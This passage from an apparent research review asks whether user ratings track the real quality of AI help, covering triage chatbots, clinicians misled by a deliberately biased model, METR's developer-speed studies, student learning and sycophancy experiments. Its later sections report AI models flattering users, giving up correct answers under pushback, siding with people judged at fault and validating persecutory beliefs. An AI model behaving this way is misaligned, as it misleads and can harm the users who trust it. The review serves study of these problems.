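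Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of the reported failure came from the way the researchers asked the questions. The original prompt required one of four letters and ruled out follow-up questions, whereas a real user would get a written answer and could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave one version of each of the 60 descriptions to six other models, in several formats. For the same four emergencies, the results were:

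| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

All the errors in the last row were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours". And 60% of the free-text answers advised more urgent care depending on something the patient should check or report. Advice to see a doctor today, and to go to hospital if the breathing gets worse, is much better than one would guess from the 50% figure, though it could still be too slow for someone whose inhaler has already failed several times.

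Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they haven't shown that it is safe. But their results make 52% a poor estimate of how often chatbots fail in emergencies. They also show that the reference standard needs as much scrutiny as the ratings, because researchers have to agree on what counts as under-triage before they can ask whether users notice it.

Two tests of more recent chatbots count the two kinds of error separately. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems, and *Large language models for late-life depression* covers depression in older people.

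| Topic | Chatbot | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Late-life depression | ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Late-life depression | Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Late-life depression | Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

Unlike Ada, most of these chatbots under-triaged (wrongly told people they could wait) more often than they over-triaged, though differences in the cases could explain some of that contrast. Comparing the chatbots within each test is more reliable, and there they differed much more in under-triage than in over-triage. In the high-risk breathing cases, under-triage ranged from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1. People usually welcome being told they can wait, so ratings might not reveal this difference.

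The pattern varies by field. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models answered correctly 89% of the time. They recognised most emergencies and were wrong more often on less urgent cases. Half of the case descriptions were emergencies, so a tool that always recommended the emergency department would have scored 50%.

### Can readers tell a good medical answer from a poor one?

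Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected opinions of medical answers whose accuracy doctors had already assessed. The journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had put to doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer them too. Four doctors judged whether each AI answer was accurate. In one experiment, 96 members of the public then rated a random selection of answers without knowing where they came from:

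| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Satisfaction (1–5) | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.03 | 4.58 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 3.77 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.55 | 3.97 |

Participants rated the more accurate AI answers higher on every measure in the table, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But a favourable verdict was weak evidence of accuracy, with a likelihood ratio of 95/87, or about 1.09. The doctors had rated 56% of the AI answers as highly accurate, and learning that a participant considered an answer valid would raise the chance that it was highly accurate only to 58%. An unfavourable verdict was more informative and would lower the chance to about 33%, but participants judged fewer than 10% of the AI answers unfavourably.

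The groups of answers ranked in the same order for satisfaction as for ease of understanding. The doctors' answers were often hurried and full of typing errors, while the AI wrote clear sentences whether or not it was right. Clarity is a plausible reason why people were at least as satisfied with the weaker AI answers as with the doctors', though this doesn't prove it.

The way doctors rated accuracy weakens the researchers' claim to have found evidence of dangerous overtrust. An answer was labelled "low accuracy" if one doctor called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so the label did not always mean the answer was wrong. The doctors also knew they were judging AI. Six other doctors, who rated the AI's and HealthTap's answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. Some "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been reasonable, in which case readers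 were right to approve of them.

The study's other limitations could bias its results in different directions. Participants imagined being patients. Real patients know more about their own symptoms and have more reason to be careful, but they may also be frightened and want to believe a reassuring answer. The study also used GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

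### When people use the chatbot themselves

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the health service's website. Each person worked through up to two invented medical scenarios. For each scenario, they had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed on the right answers in advance.

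When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right level of care 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in only about a third of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models date from 2024, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but newer models may still perform better alone than when people use them.

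After the scenarios, participants said whether they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. People who had used OpenAI's GPT-4o were clearly more likely than the control group to say they would, although they had made no better decisions in the scenarios. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, using GPT-4o is the most likely cause of their higher opinion.

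As with Ada and Symptoma, a more favourable reading is that users may have noticed GPT-4o was better without managing to benefit from it. On its own, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 65% of the time, compared with 56% for Command R+ and 49% for Llama 3. People who used Command R+ or Llama 3 were not significantly more likely than the control group to recommend language models. But Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions on its own, so the ratings didn't follow every kind of accuracy.

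In the conversations, people seem to have been only slightly able to tell the models' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. On average, the models mentioned about two possible conditions, and 34% of their suggestions were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions in people's final answers. If everyone had chosen only from the models' suggestions, a correct suggestion would have been about 1.2 times as likely to make the final list as an incorrect one. This is a rough estimate because some people added their own ideas, but it is close to the weak likelihood ratio in the study by Shekar and colleagues. People did have some sense of when they were wrong, since they were more confident on average when they had chosen the right level of care.

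Part of the problem was that people didn't know what to tell the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache started, but a patient who doesn't know this matters has no reason to rate the chatbot lower for not asking.

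## Do people judge decision aids by the quality of the decision?

A decision aid is a tool that informs a person's choice, such as a leaflet that compares two cancer treatments or software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. Because the person makes the final choice, they can still decide badly after good advice, or recognise bad advice and avoid harm. In the British experiment with invented medical scenarios, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing to recommend language models, but their decisions were no better than the control group's.

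Liking a decision aid, feeling confident in the decision and making a good decision are three separate outcomes. Suppose a woman compares mortgages on a website that lists only lenders who pay it a commission. She may enjoy using the site and feel sure of her choice but pay too much because the cheapest lender wasn't listed. If she never hears of that lender, her rating of the site and her confidence won't reflect the problem.

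### Patient decision aids

Many medical choices have no single right answer, such as whether to have a knee replaced or keep managing the pain. A patient decision aid, usually a pamphlet, video or website, sets out the benefits and harms of each option and helps patients work out which of these matter most to them. Because researchers can't score the final choice as right or wrong, they check whether patients understood the facts and chose the option that fits what they say they care about.

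Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* (2024) reviews 209 randomised trials with 107,698 adults. Compared with usual care, the aids had these effects:

| Outcome | Trials | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Choice matched the patient's informed values | 21 | 1.75 times as likely |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 25 | 1.94 times as likely |
| Knowledge | 107 | 11.9 points higher out of 100 |
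| Feeling uninformed | 58 | 10.0 points lower |
| Feeling unsure of one's own values | 55 | 7.9 points lower |
| Regret about the decision | 22 | 1.2 points lower, possibly by chance |

Patients who used the aids knew more and also felt better informed, so their self-assessment was accurate in this respect. But it was not clear that they regretted their decisions less than other patients did. Cochrane counts regret as a possible harm, so by that standard the result is good news. Someone who used regret to measure the quality of decisions, though, would have concluded that the aids achieved nothing. The comparison is rough, because different trials measured different outcomes and regret may already have been low in both groups.

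More basically, satisfaction with a decision is a poor measure of its quality because it also reflects the outcome. Suppose an operation relieves knee pain in 80 out of 100 patients. One group of patients chooses it because they understand these odds and care a lot about walking. Another group chooses it because a brochure said it always works. Only the first group made an informed decision. But about 80% of each group will have less pain and will probably be happy with their choice, so their satisfaction mostly measures how well the operation works.

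Only 21 of the 209 trials reported whether patients' choices matched their informed values, the outcome closest to decision quality, so Cochrane has only moderate confidence in that result. According to NZ Doctor, a magazine for doctors in New Zealand, none of the trials measured whether patients got the health outcomes they had said they wanted.

These trials compare aids with usual care, so they don't show whether patients would notice if an aid unfairly favored one option. A leaflet that exaggerated the benefits of a screening test could leave readers feeling well informed and sure of their values. It could even raise their scores on a knowledge test if the answer key came from the same leaflet. As with dental X-rays, the reference standard has to come from a source other than the aid being tested.

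### Biased advice to clinicians

Clinicians should be better than patients at recognising bad medical advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians could recognise advice that was deliberately biased in one direction. They showed more than 450 American clinicians descriptions of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

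Each clinician saw six AI predictions. Some came from an ordinary model and some from a model that the researchers had biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction, a chest X-ray that highlighted the areas the AI had relied on.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with explanations. The difference between 11.3 and 9.1 could easily be due to chance.

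The explanations gave clues to the bias by showing that the AI relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians who recognised the advice as bad could have ignored it and kept their accuracy at about 73%. The diagnoses therefore show that many clinicians accepted the advice, whatever they might have said about the AI in a survey.

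This is good evidence that experts can miss a directional bias, because the researchers had created the bias and knew its direction. But each clinician saw only a few biased predictions and never learned how the patients fared. Doctors who used the same model in a hospital for months might notice that it kept diagnosing pneumonia in old people, but they might see nothing odd in that, since pneumonia is common at that age.

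Other research also gives little reason to expect explanations to solve the problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and an explanation, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 118 people without medical expertise were randomly shown one of three types of explanation, and one type did clearly better than the others on understanding, trust and satisfaction. A developer might reasonably choose that type because people like it, but would still need to test whether it improves diagnoses.

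### How often doctors follow wrong advice

Most AI tools for doctors are right much more often than the biased model was, so overall figures can make the risk of following wrong advice look tiny. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI's prediction. Accuracy fell after the AI's help in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and improvements were more common.

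However, the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so pathologists seldom had a chance to follow a wrong prediction. The researchers judged that a pathologist had adopted the AI's mistake in 12 observations, which is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the AI's mistakes. The pathologists would probably have got some of those 120 cases wrong anyway, so the AI probably misled them in more than 10% of the cases they would have got right alone. They had good reason to be satisfied with the tool overall, but their satisfaction would be weak evidence of how well they handled its mistakes.

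Trials of language models give a mixed picture. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without one:

- In 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone.
- In 2025, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer.
- In 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

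In the two later trials, doctors who worked with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. If they could reliably tell good suggestions from bad, they should have been able to keep the good ones, correct the rest and outperform either doctors or the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also mentions a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations themselves contained errors.

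The two findings in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) are compatible, because a tool that is usually right can improve a doctor's average accuracy while still misleading the doctor when it is wrong. Unlike the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the three trials of language models did not test a bias in a known direction, so they are better evidence about how well doctors use AI advice in general than about whether doctors would notice such a bias.

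### Programmers who thought they were faster

To decide whether to use an AI tool at all, people also need to know how much it helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared programmers' estimates with measured times. They work at METR, which tests what AI systems can do.

They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. The researchers estimated

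change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

and adjusted the result for how long the developers had expected each task to take.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

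A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but developers believed afterward that it had taken about 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but even if it was only 2%, the developers were far off in believing that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The developers judged time fairly well in general, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long the tasks took. But to judge the effect of AI, they also needed to know how long the same task would have taken with AI if they had worked without it, or without AI if they had used it, and nobody did a task twice. Each developer completed an average of eight or nine tasks with AI and about seven without. The tasks differed in length, so a 19% slowdown would have been hard to notice.

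This explains why developers might not have known the answer, but not why their estimates were too favourable on average. They had expected to save a lot of time, and their estimates afterwards were close to their forecasts, so they may have relied on what they already believed. Some also said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. The researchers doubt that the developers did so only because they misjudged their speed. That seems right, since a programmer may sensibly prefer work that takes longer but is less tiring. Their continued use was good evidence that they valued the tool, but an employer would have been wrong to take it as evidence that they worked faster.

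The trial shows bias in the developers' estimates of how much AI had helped, but it doesn't show directional bias in the AI's output. The code that developers submitted seemed to be of similar quality with and without AI, partly because they checked and corrected what the AI wrote.

### METR's later results

The study tested experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising the result to other programmers or later tools. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust conclusion than the slowdown.

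METR (2026) published an update in February based on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools:

| Developers | Effect of AI on time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second study, 10 of the original developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second study, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

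METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers these figures a poor guide to how much, because many developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

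The missing tasks were probably ones where AI helped most, so METR expects the true benefit to be larger than its estimates. The experiment also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have discouraged some people from taking part, but the developers' enthusiasm for AI still made its benefit harder to measure.

If the returning developers had again estimated a saving of about 20%, they might well have been right. That would not mean they had become better at judging, because the same estimate was badly wrong for the earlier tools. People who believe that AI saves them 20% whichever tool they use will sometimes be right, but their belief can't help anyone tell which tools are useful.

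METR (2026) also surveyed a broader group of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave lower figures, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times. METR prefers the questions about value because AI may let someone build an impressive dashboard in an hour even though nobody needed it.

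Even the estimates of value show signs of exaggeration. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. They might have corrected a real bias or overcorrected, and the survey results don't show which.

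Looking back to March 2025, respondents typically estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first trial, which was running that month, measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so the two results don't contradict each other. METR still considers surveys useful because they are cheap and can cover work that experiments can't, but it doesn't treat the answers as measurements of productivity.

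### Students who practised with a chatbot

Students face a similar problem when they use AI to study. They can see that it helped them finish an exercise, but not how much they would have learned without it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help.

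One group practised with only their books and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third could use GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had the correct solutions and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes a survey the pupils completed after each exam.

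| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score | Own rating of the exam, compared with the books group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% | n/a |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% | No clear difference |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% | Higher |

GPT Base raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by 17%. The researchers conclude that pupils were too optimistic, because those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse. This is the best-known finding about the pupils' opinions, but the survey was too imprecise to show it convincingly.

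Pupils with higher grades the year before did better in the exams and also rated their own performance higher, which gives a rough idea of how self-ratings change with real scores. If the same relationship held for the effect of GPT Base, pupils fully aware of their lower scores would have rated themselves about 0.10 lower on the scale used in the analysis. Their ratings were 0.02 lower, with a margin of error of about 0.15, which is too wide to show whether pupils noticed the harm.

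The evidence about GPT Tutor is stronger. Pupils who used it scored almost exactly the same in the exam as pupils who had used books, but rated their performance 0.13 higher, with a margin of error of 0.11. They also rated the practice session as clearly more useful for the exam than the books group did, and were willing to give up nearly four minutes more of exam time to have the AI's help.

Both groups might have had good reasons to like the chatbots, such as less frustration while they practised. GPT Tutor pupils also solved far more practice problems with help. But anyone who judged the tool by how useful pupils found it for the exam would have wrongly expected better exam results.

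Wrong answers don't seem to explain the damage from GPT Base. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes in method lowered pupils' practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam questions. If pupils had learned the wrong method, their scores on those questions should have fallen too. The researchers think most pupils copied the answers without trying to understand them. A chatbot that was always right might have done just as much harm, so this is a case of misjudged benefit, not directional bias in the tool.

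Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. They contrast this with surveys in which students report little change in how they study. Most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, an educational publisher.

### When liking and benefit go together

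Students' opinions of AI can also be roughly accurate. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. AI was allowed in only half of the laboratory sessions. All the students then took a test without help, and another about a week later.

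Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second. They enjoyed the work 11% more, and 88% of users called AI helpful. The group with AI gave estimates of its effect on their scores that were close to the measured effect, while the group without it guessed too high.

These students may have learned from using the tool, unlike the developers, whose estimates had barely moved. Or they may have shared a general belief that AI helps a little, which happened to be true here. Students who had the AI write for them no longer produced better essays a week later, so if students could judge their own benefit, this group should have given lower estimates than those who had asked it for explanations. But only 9% of the AI users had it write for them, too few for a reliable comparison.

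The results probably differ from the Turkish ones largely because the students used the chatbots differently. The undergraduates most often asked for explanations, whereas the pupils with GPT Base most often asked for answers. The studies also differed in the students' age, the subject and the model. But neither group gave an ordinary chatbot clearly bad ratings, although it helped one group learn and harmed the other's learning.

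ConsultantLive's *AI Tools Improve Patient Knowledge of and Confidence in Optometric Information* describes a study of 384 adults in which satisfaction and knowledge also rose together. Half received standard care, and half also used an AI tool that asked about their symptoms, explained eye conditions and recommended types of lenses.

| | With the AI tool | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in knowledge | 35% | 20% |
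| Increase in confidence about decisions | 40% | 15% |
| Satisfied | 80% | 60% |

This fits the Cochrane result that people who learn more from an aid also feel better informed. If it holds up, satisfaction was a reasonable sign that the tool taught patients something. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to groups, and patients knew whether they were using the new tool. That could have raised their satisfaction and confidence even if the tool added little, although it is less likely to explain their better scores on a 15-question test.

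The study did not measure whether patients chose suitable glasses. If the tool had recommended unnecessarily expensive lenses to everyone, patients could have learned a lot about their eyes, felt confident and still made a poor choice.

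## Do users prefer assistants that agree with them?

Experiments show that people often rate assistants lower for disagreeing with them. This matters because people often have an opinion before they consult a chatbot. Someone who asks whether a home office is tax-deductible, for example, may have been claiming it for years. A sycophantic chatbot can therefore get high ratings for wrong answers by agreeing with users who are mistaken. But extra flattery doesn't always raise ratings, and it isn't clear whether people object to the disagreement or to how the assistant expresses it.

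### A candid assistant and an agreeable one

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and keep to its answer unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason to reconsider. They told the "soft-sycophantic" version to support users and criticise them only gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" version to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The default version had no such instructions.

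On ordinary exam questions, all four versions scored 53% or 54%, so the instructions had not changed how much the model knew. The researchers then used TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a different answer. Separately, 200 Americans each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated that version on scales from 1 to 5.

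| Version | Final accuracy after repeated challenges | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Respectfulness, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | n/a | n/a |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

Average satisfaction was 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the default (the differences in the table include a statistical adjustment). Participants also trusted the objective version less. A company choosing between the two by ratings would pick the default, which more readily abandons correct answers. The strong claim about tuning for approval requires this kind of conflict between ratings and correctness.

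However, nobody rated the answers in the accuracy test. Whether a four-day week should become standard is a matter of opinion, so participants who disliked the objective version were not rejecting a correct answer. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't say whether users would prefer less accurate answers in the same conversation. The accuracy test also favours models that never change their answers. Such a model would do well when a user argues for a wrong answer, but it would be exasperating, and sometimes wrong, when the user had a good point.

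Making the model more sycophantic than the default did not significantly raise its ratings. The default may already have been agreeable enough. On one set of questions, where 50% would be neutral, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective version and 90% for the hard-sycophantic one. The default's average rating was also already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a quarter-point difference in either direction.

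So a developer who looked only at these ratings would have had no reason to make the default more sycophantic, but probably wouldn't have noticed if an update had done so by accident. The hard-sycophantic version gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure, and its users were about as satisfied as users of the default.

On average, participants became more confident in their opinions, and the change did not differ significantly between versions. But their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the default. That could be a benefit, since a good debating partner points out weaknesses in an argument. But because there was no right answer, the study can't show whether participants were right to lose confidence.

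### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Personal disputes provide a rough standard of correctness, because outsiders can vote on who was at fault. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI models available in 2025 on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

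The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that supported or criticised what they had done.

Participants rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeing AI 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions in the two experiments with a reported percentage. In the live chats, people whose AI agreed with them felt 25% more in the right about the conflict and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. These effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

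In the imagined disputes, people gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted the readers' verdict. If that verdict was right, their approval was evidence against correctness, as it was for the antibiotic prescriptions. Participants didn't seem to see the agreeing AI as biased. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that people called the AI "objective" or "fair" about as often when it agreed with them as when it didn't.

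The live chats are weaker evidence about correctness because no outsider had judged who was at fault. The critical chatbot had instructions to treat whatever the user had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the people it condemned must have behaved reasonably, and they were right to give it a low rating. The difference in rated quality was surprisingly small, at about half a point on a seven-point scale, given that the comparison was between a chatbot that always took the user's side and one that always took the other side.

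None of the experiments included a neutral reply. The researchers found that people often interpreted neutral replies as agreement, which also makes it hard to design an assistant that doesn't take sides.

### Ratings in real conversations

Paid participants may not behave like people who turn to a chatbot with a serious problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values.

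An AI classifier rated 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 for their potential to distort the user's view of reality. It found severe potential in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. In some, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a summary of the research, notes that even a very low rate affects many people when so many use AI.

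In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits the experiments, but the topic of conversation could explain some of it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations may also get more thumbs-downs because a programmer can easily tell that an answer failed when the code crashes. Comparing ratings within the same topic would help show how much of the difference is due to topic.

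The classifier may also have misjudged some conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so these ratings could include mild cases rated as moderate.

The Decoder reports that approval fell below average in conversations with signs that users had acted on the AI's advice or moral judgements, and some users said they should have trusted their intuition. The classifier relied partly on expressions of regret to identify these conversations, so it was more likely to find unhappy users than contented ones. The lower ratings therefore may not mean that people correct their ratings once they see the consequences.

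Approval did not fall in the same way among people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them. Some of the difference may be because the classifier could identify these cases without any sign of regret. The beliefs themselves may explain the rest, because they can affect how people interpret a bad outcome. While someone who gets an angry reply to a message Claude wrote knows that something went wrong, a person who believes that colleagues are spying on them may take the colleagues' alarm as further proof.

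### When agreement costs the user something

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues had the same people rate a chatbot and do a task with measurable results. They asked 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two prediction programs, each with four planted mistakes. The students used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other. They achieved 4.8% with the sycophantic chatbot and 49.3% with the corrective one, on a scale where 0% means no improvement and 100% means as good as a fully repaired program.

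Despite this gap, the students did not rate the corrective chatbot significantly higher for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. In interviews, 17 of the 24 (71%) described no difference related to sycophancy. Some noticed that the conversations went differently but blamed themselves. One student thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it poor questions.

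The experiment is too small to show that the two chatbots were equally popular, because the researchers designed it to detect only fairly large differences. The students were also partly aware of the problem. They rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas and thought their program had improved more when they used it. Asking users about their results may therefore reveal a problem that they would not report when asked how helpful the chatbot was.

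The corrective chatbot correctly told one student that the program was overfitting, which means learning the quirks of its training examples instead of a general pattern. The student was sure that it wasn't, ignored the advice, and later rated the chatbot as unreliable, still believing it had been wrong.

Another AI model with access to the solutions identified the student's misunderstanding for both chatbots. This gave the corrective chatbot an advantage that ordinary assistants lack. The researchers also encouraged students to state their own theories before asking for help, because the chatbots behaved much the same when students asked open questions such as what was wrong with the code. The gap would probably be smaller in everyday use, where a chatbot often doesn't detect that the user is mistaken.

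Agreement can also do little harm if the user has no serious misconception. In a second study, Naveed and Fain asked 198 people to write two emails, one complaining to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They then revised their emails with feedback from one of the four versions of the model. People who used the objective version added 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic version, but their final emails were no better.

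An AI grader scored the emails from 0 to 5 without being told which version each person had used. Average scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points, and the final scores were nearly identical across versions after adjusting for the quality of the first draft. The margin of error was about 0.15 points, so the study could have missed only a small difference. The emails were easy to write, though, since most people probably know how to complain about headphones without an expert's help.

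### How much flattery people will accept

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested whether people always like an assistant more when it agrees with them more. They used AI replies to people describing conflicts at work or in their personal lives. The replies ranged from criticism of the user through neutrality, polite support and strong praise to glorification. About 1,000 participants each read several scenarios with replies and rated the AI.

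Participants trusted the neutral or politely supportive replies most and rated them the most competent, with lower ratings for critical replies and excessive praise. They generally found the politely supportive replies warmest, but when the scenario was about a personal relationship, perceived warmth rose again for the most extreme flattery, perhaps because someone who has just quarrelled with a friend wants an ally more than a balanced opinion.

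These results fit the finding that making GPT-5.4-mini more sycophantic than its default didn't raise its ratings. They are also compatible with the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose experiment compared only agreement and condemnation, so it couldn't show that something between condemnation and extreme praise would be more popular than either.

But the questionnaire may have made people unusually alert to flattery, because it also asked whether the AI was just telling them what they wanted to hear and whether its praise seemed exaggerated. Participants saw several replies, so they could compare effusive ones with calmer ones. A user who talks to only one chatbot and isn't asked such questions may be slower to lose trust in it.

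Different kinds of sycophancy also seem to affect people differently. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. Statistical analysis of the ratings identified three components: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's views without questioning them), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation).

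The table gives each component's correlation with three favourable judgements, in two samples of nearly 300 people. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect opposite.

| Component | Trust | Quality of information | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.26 and 0.26 | 0.29 and 0.32 |
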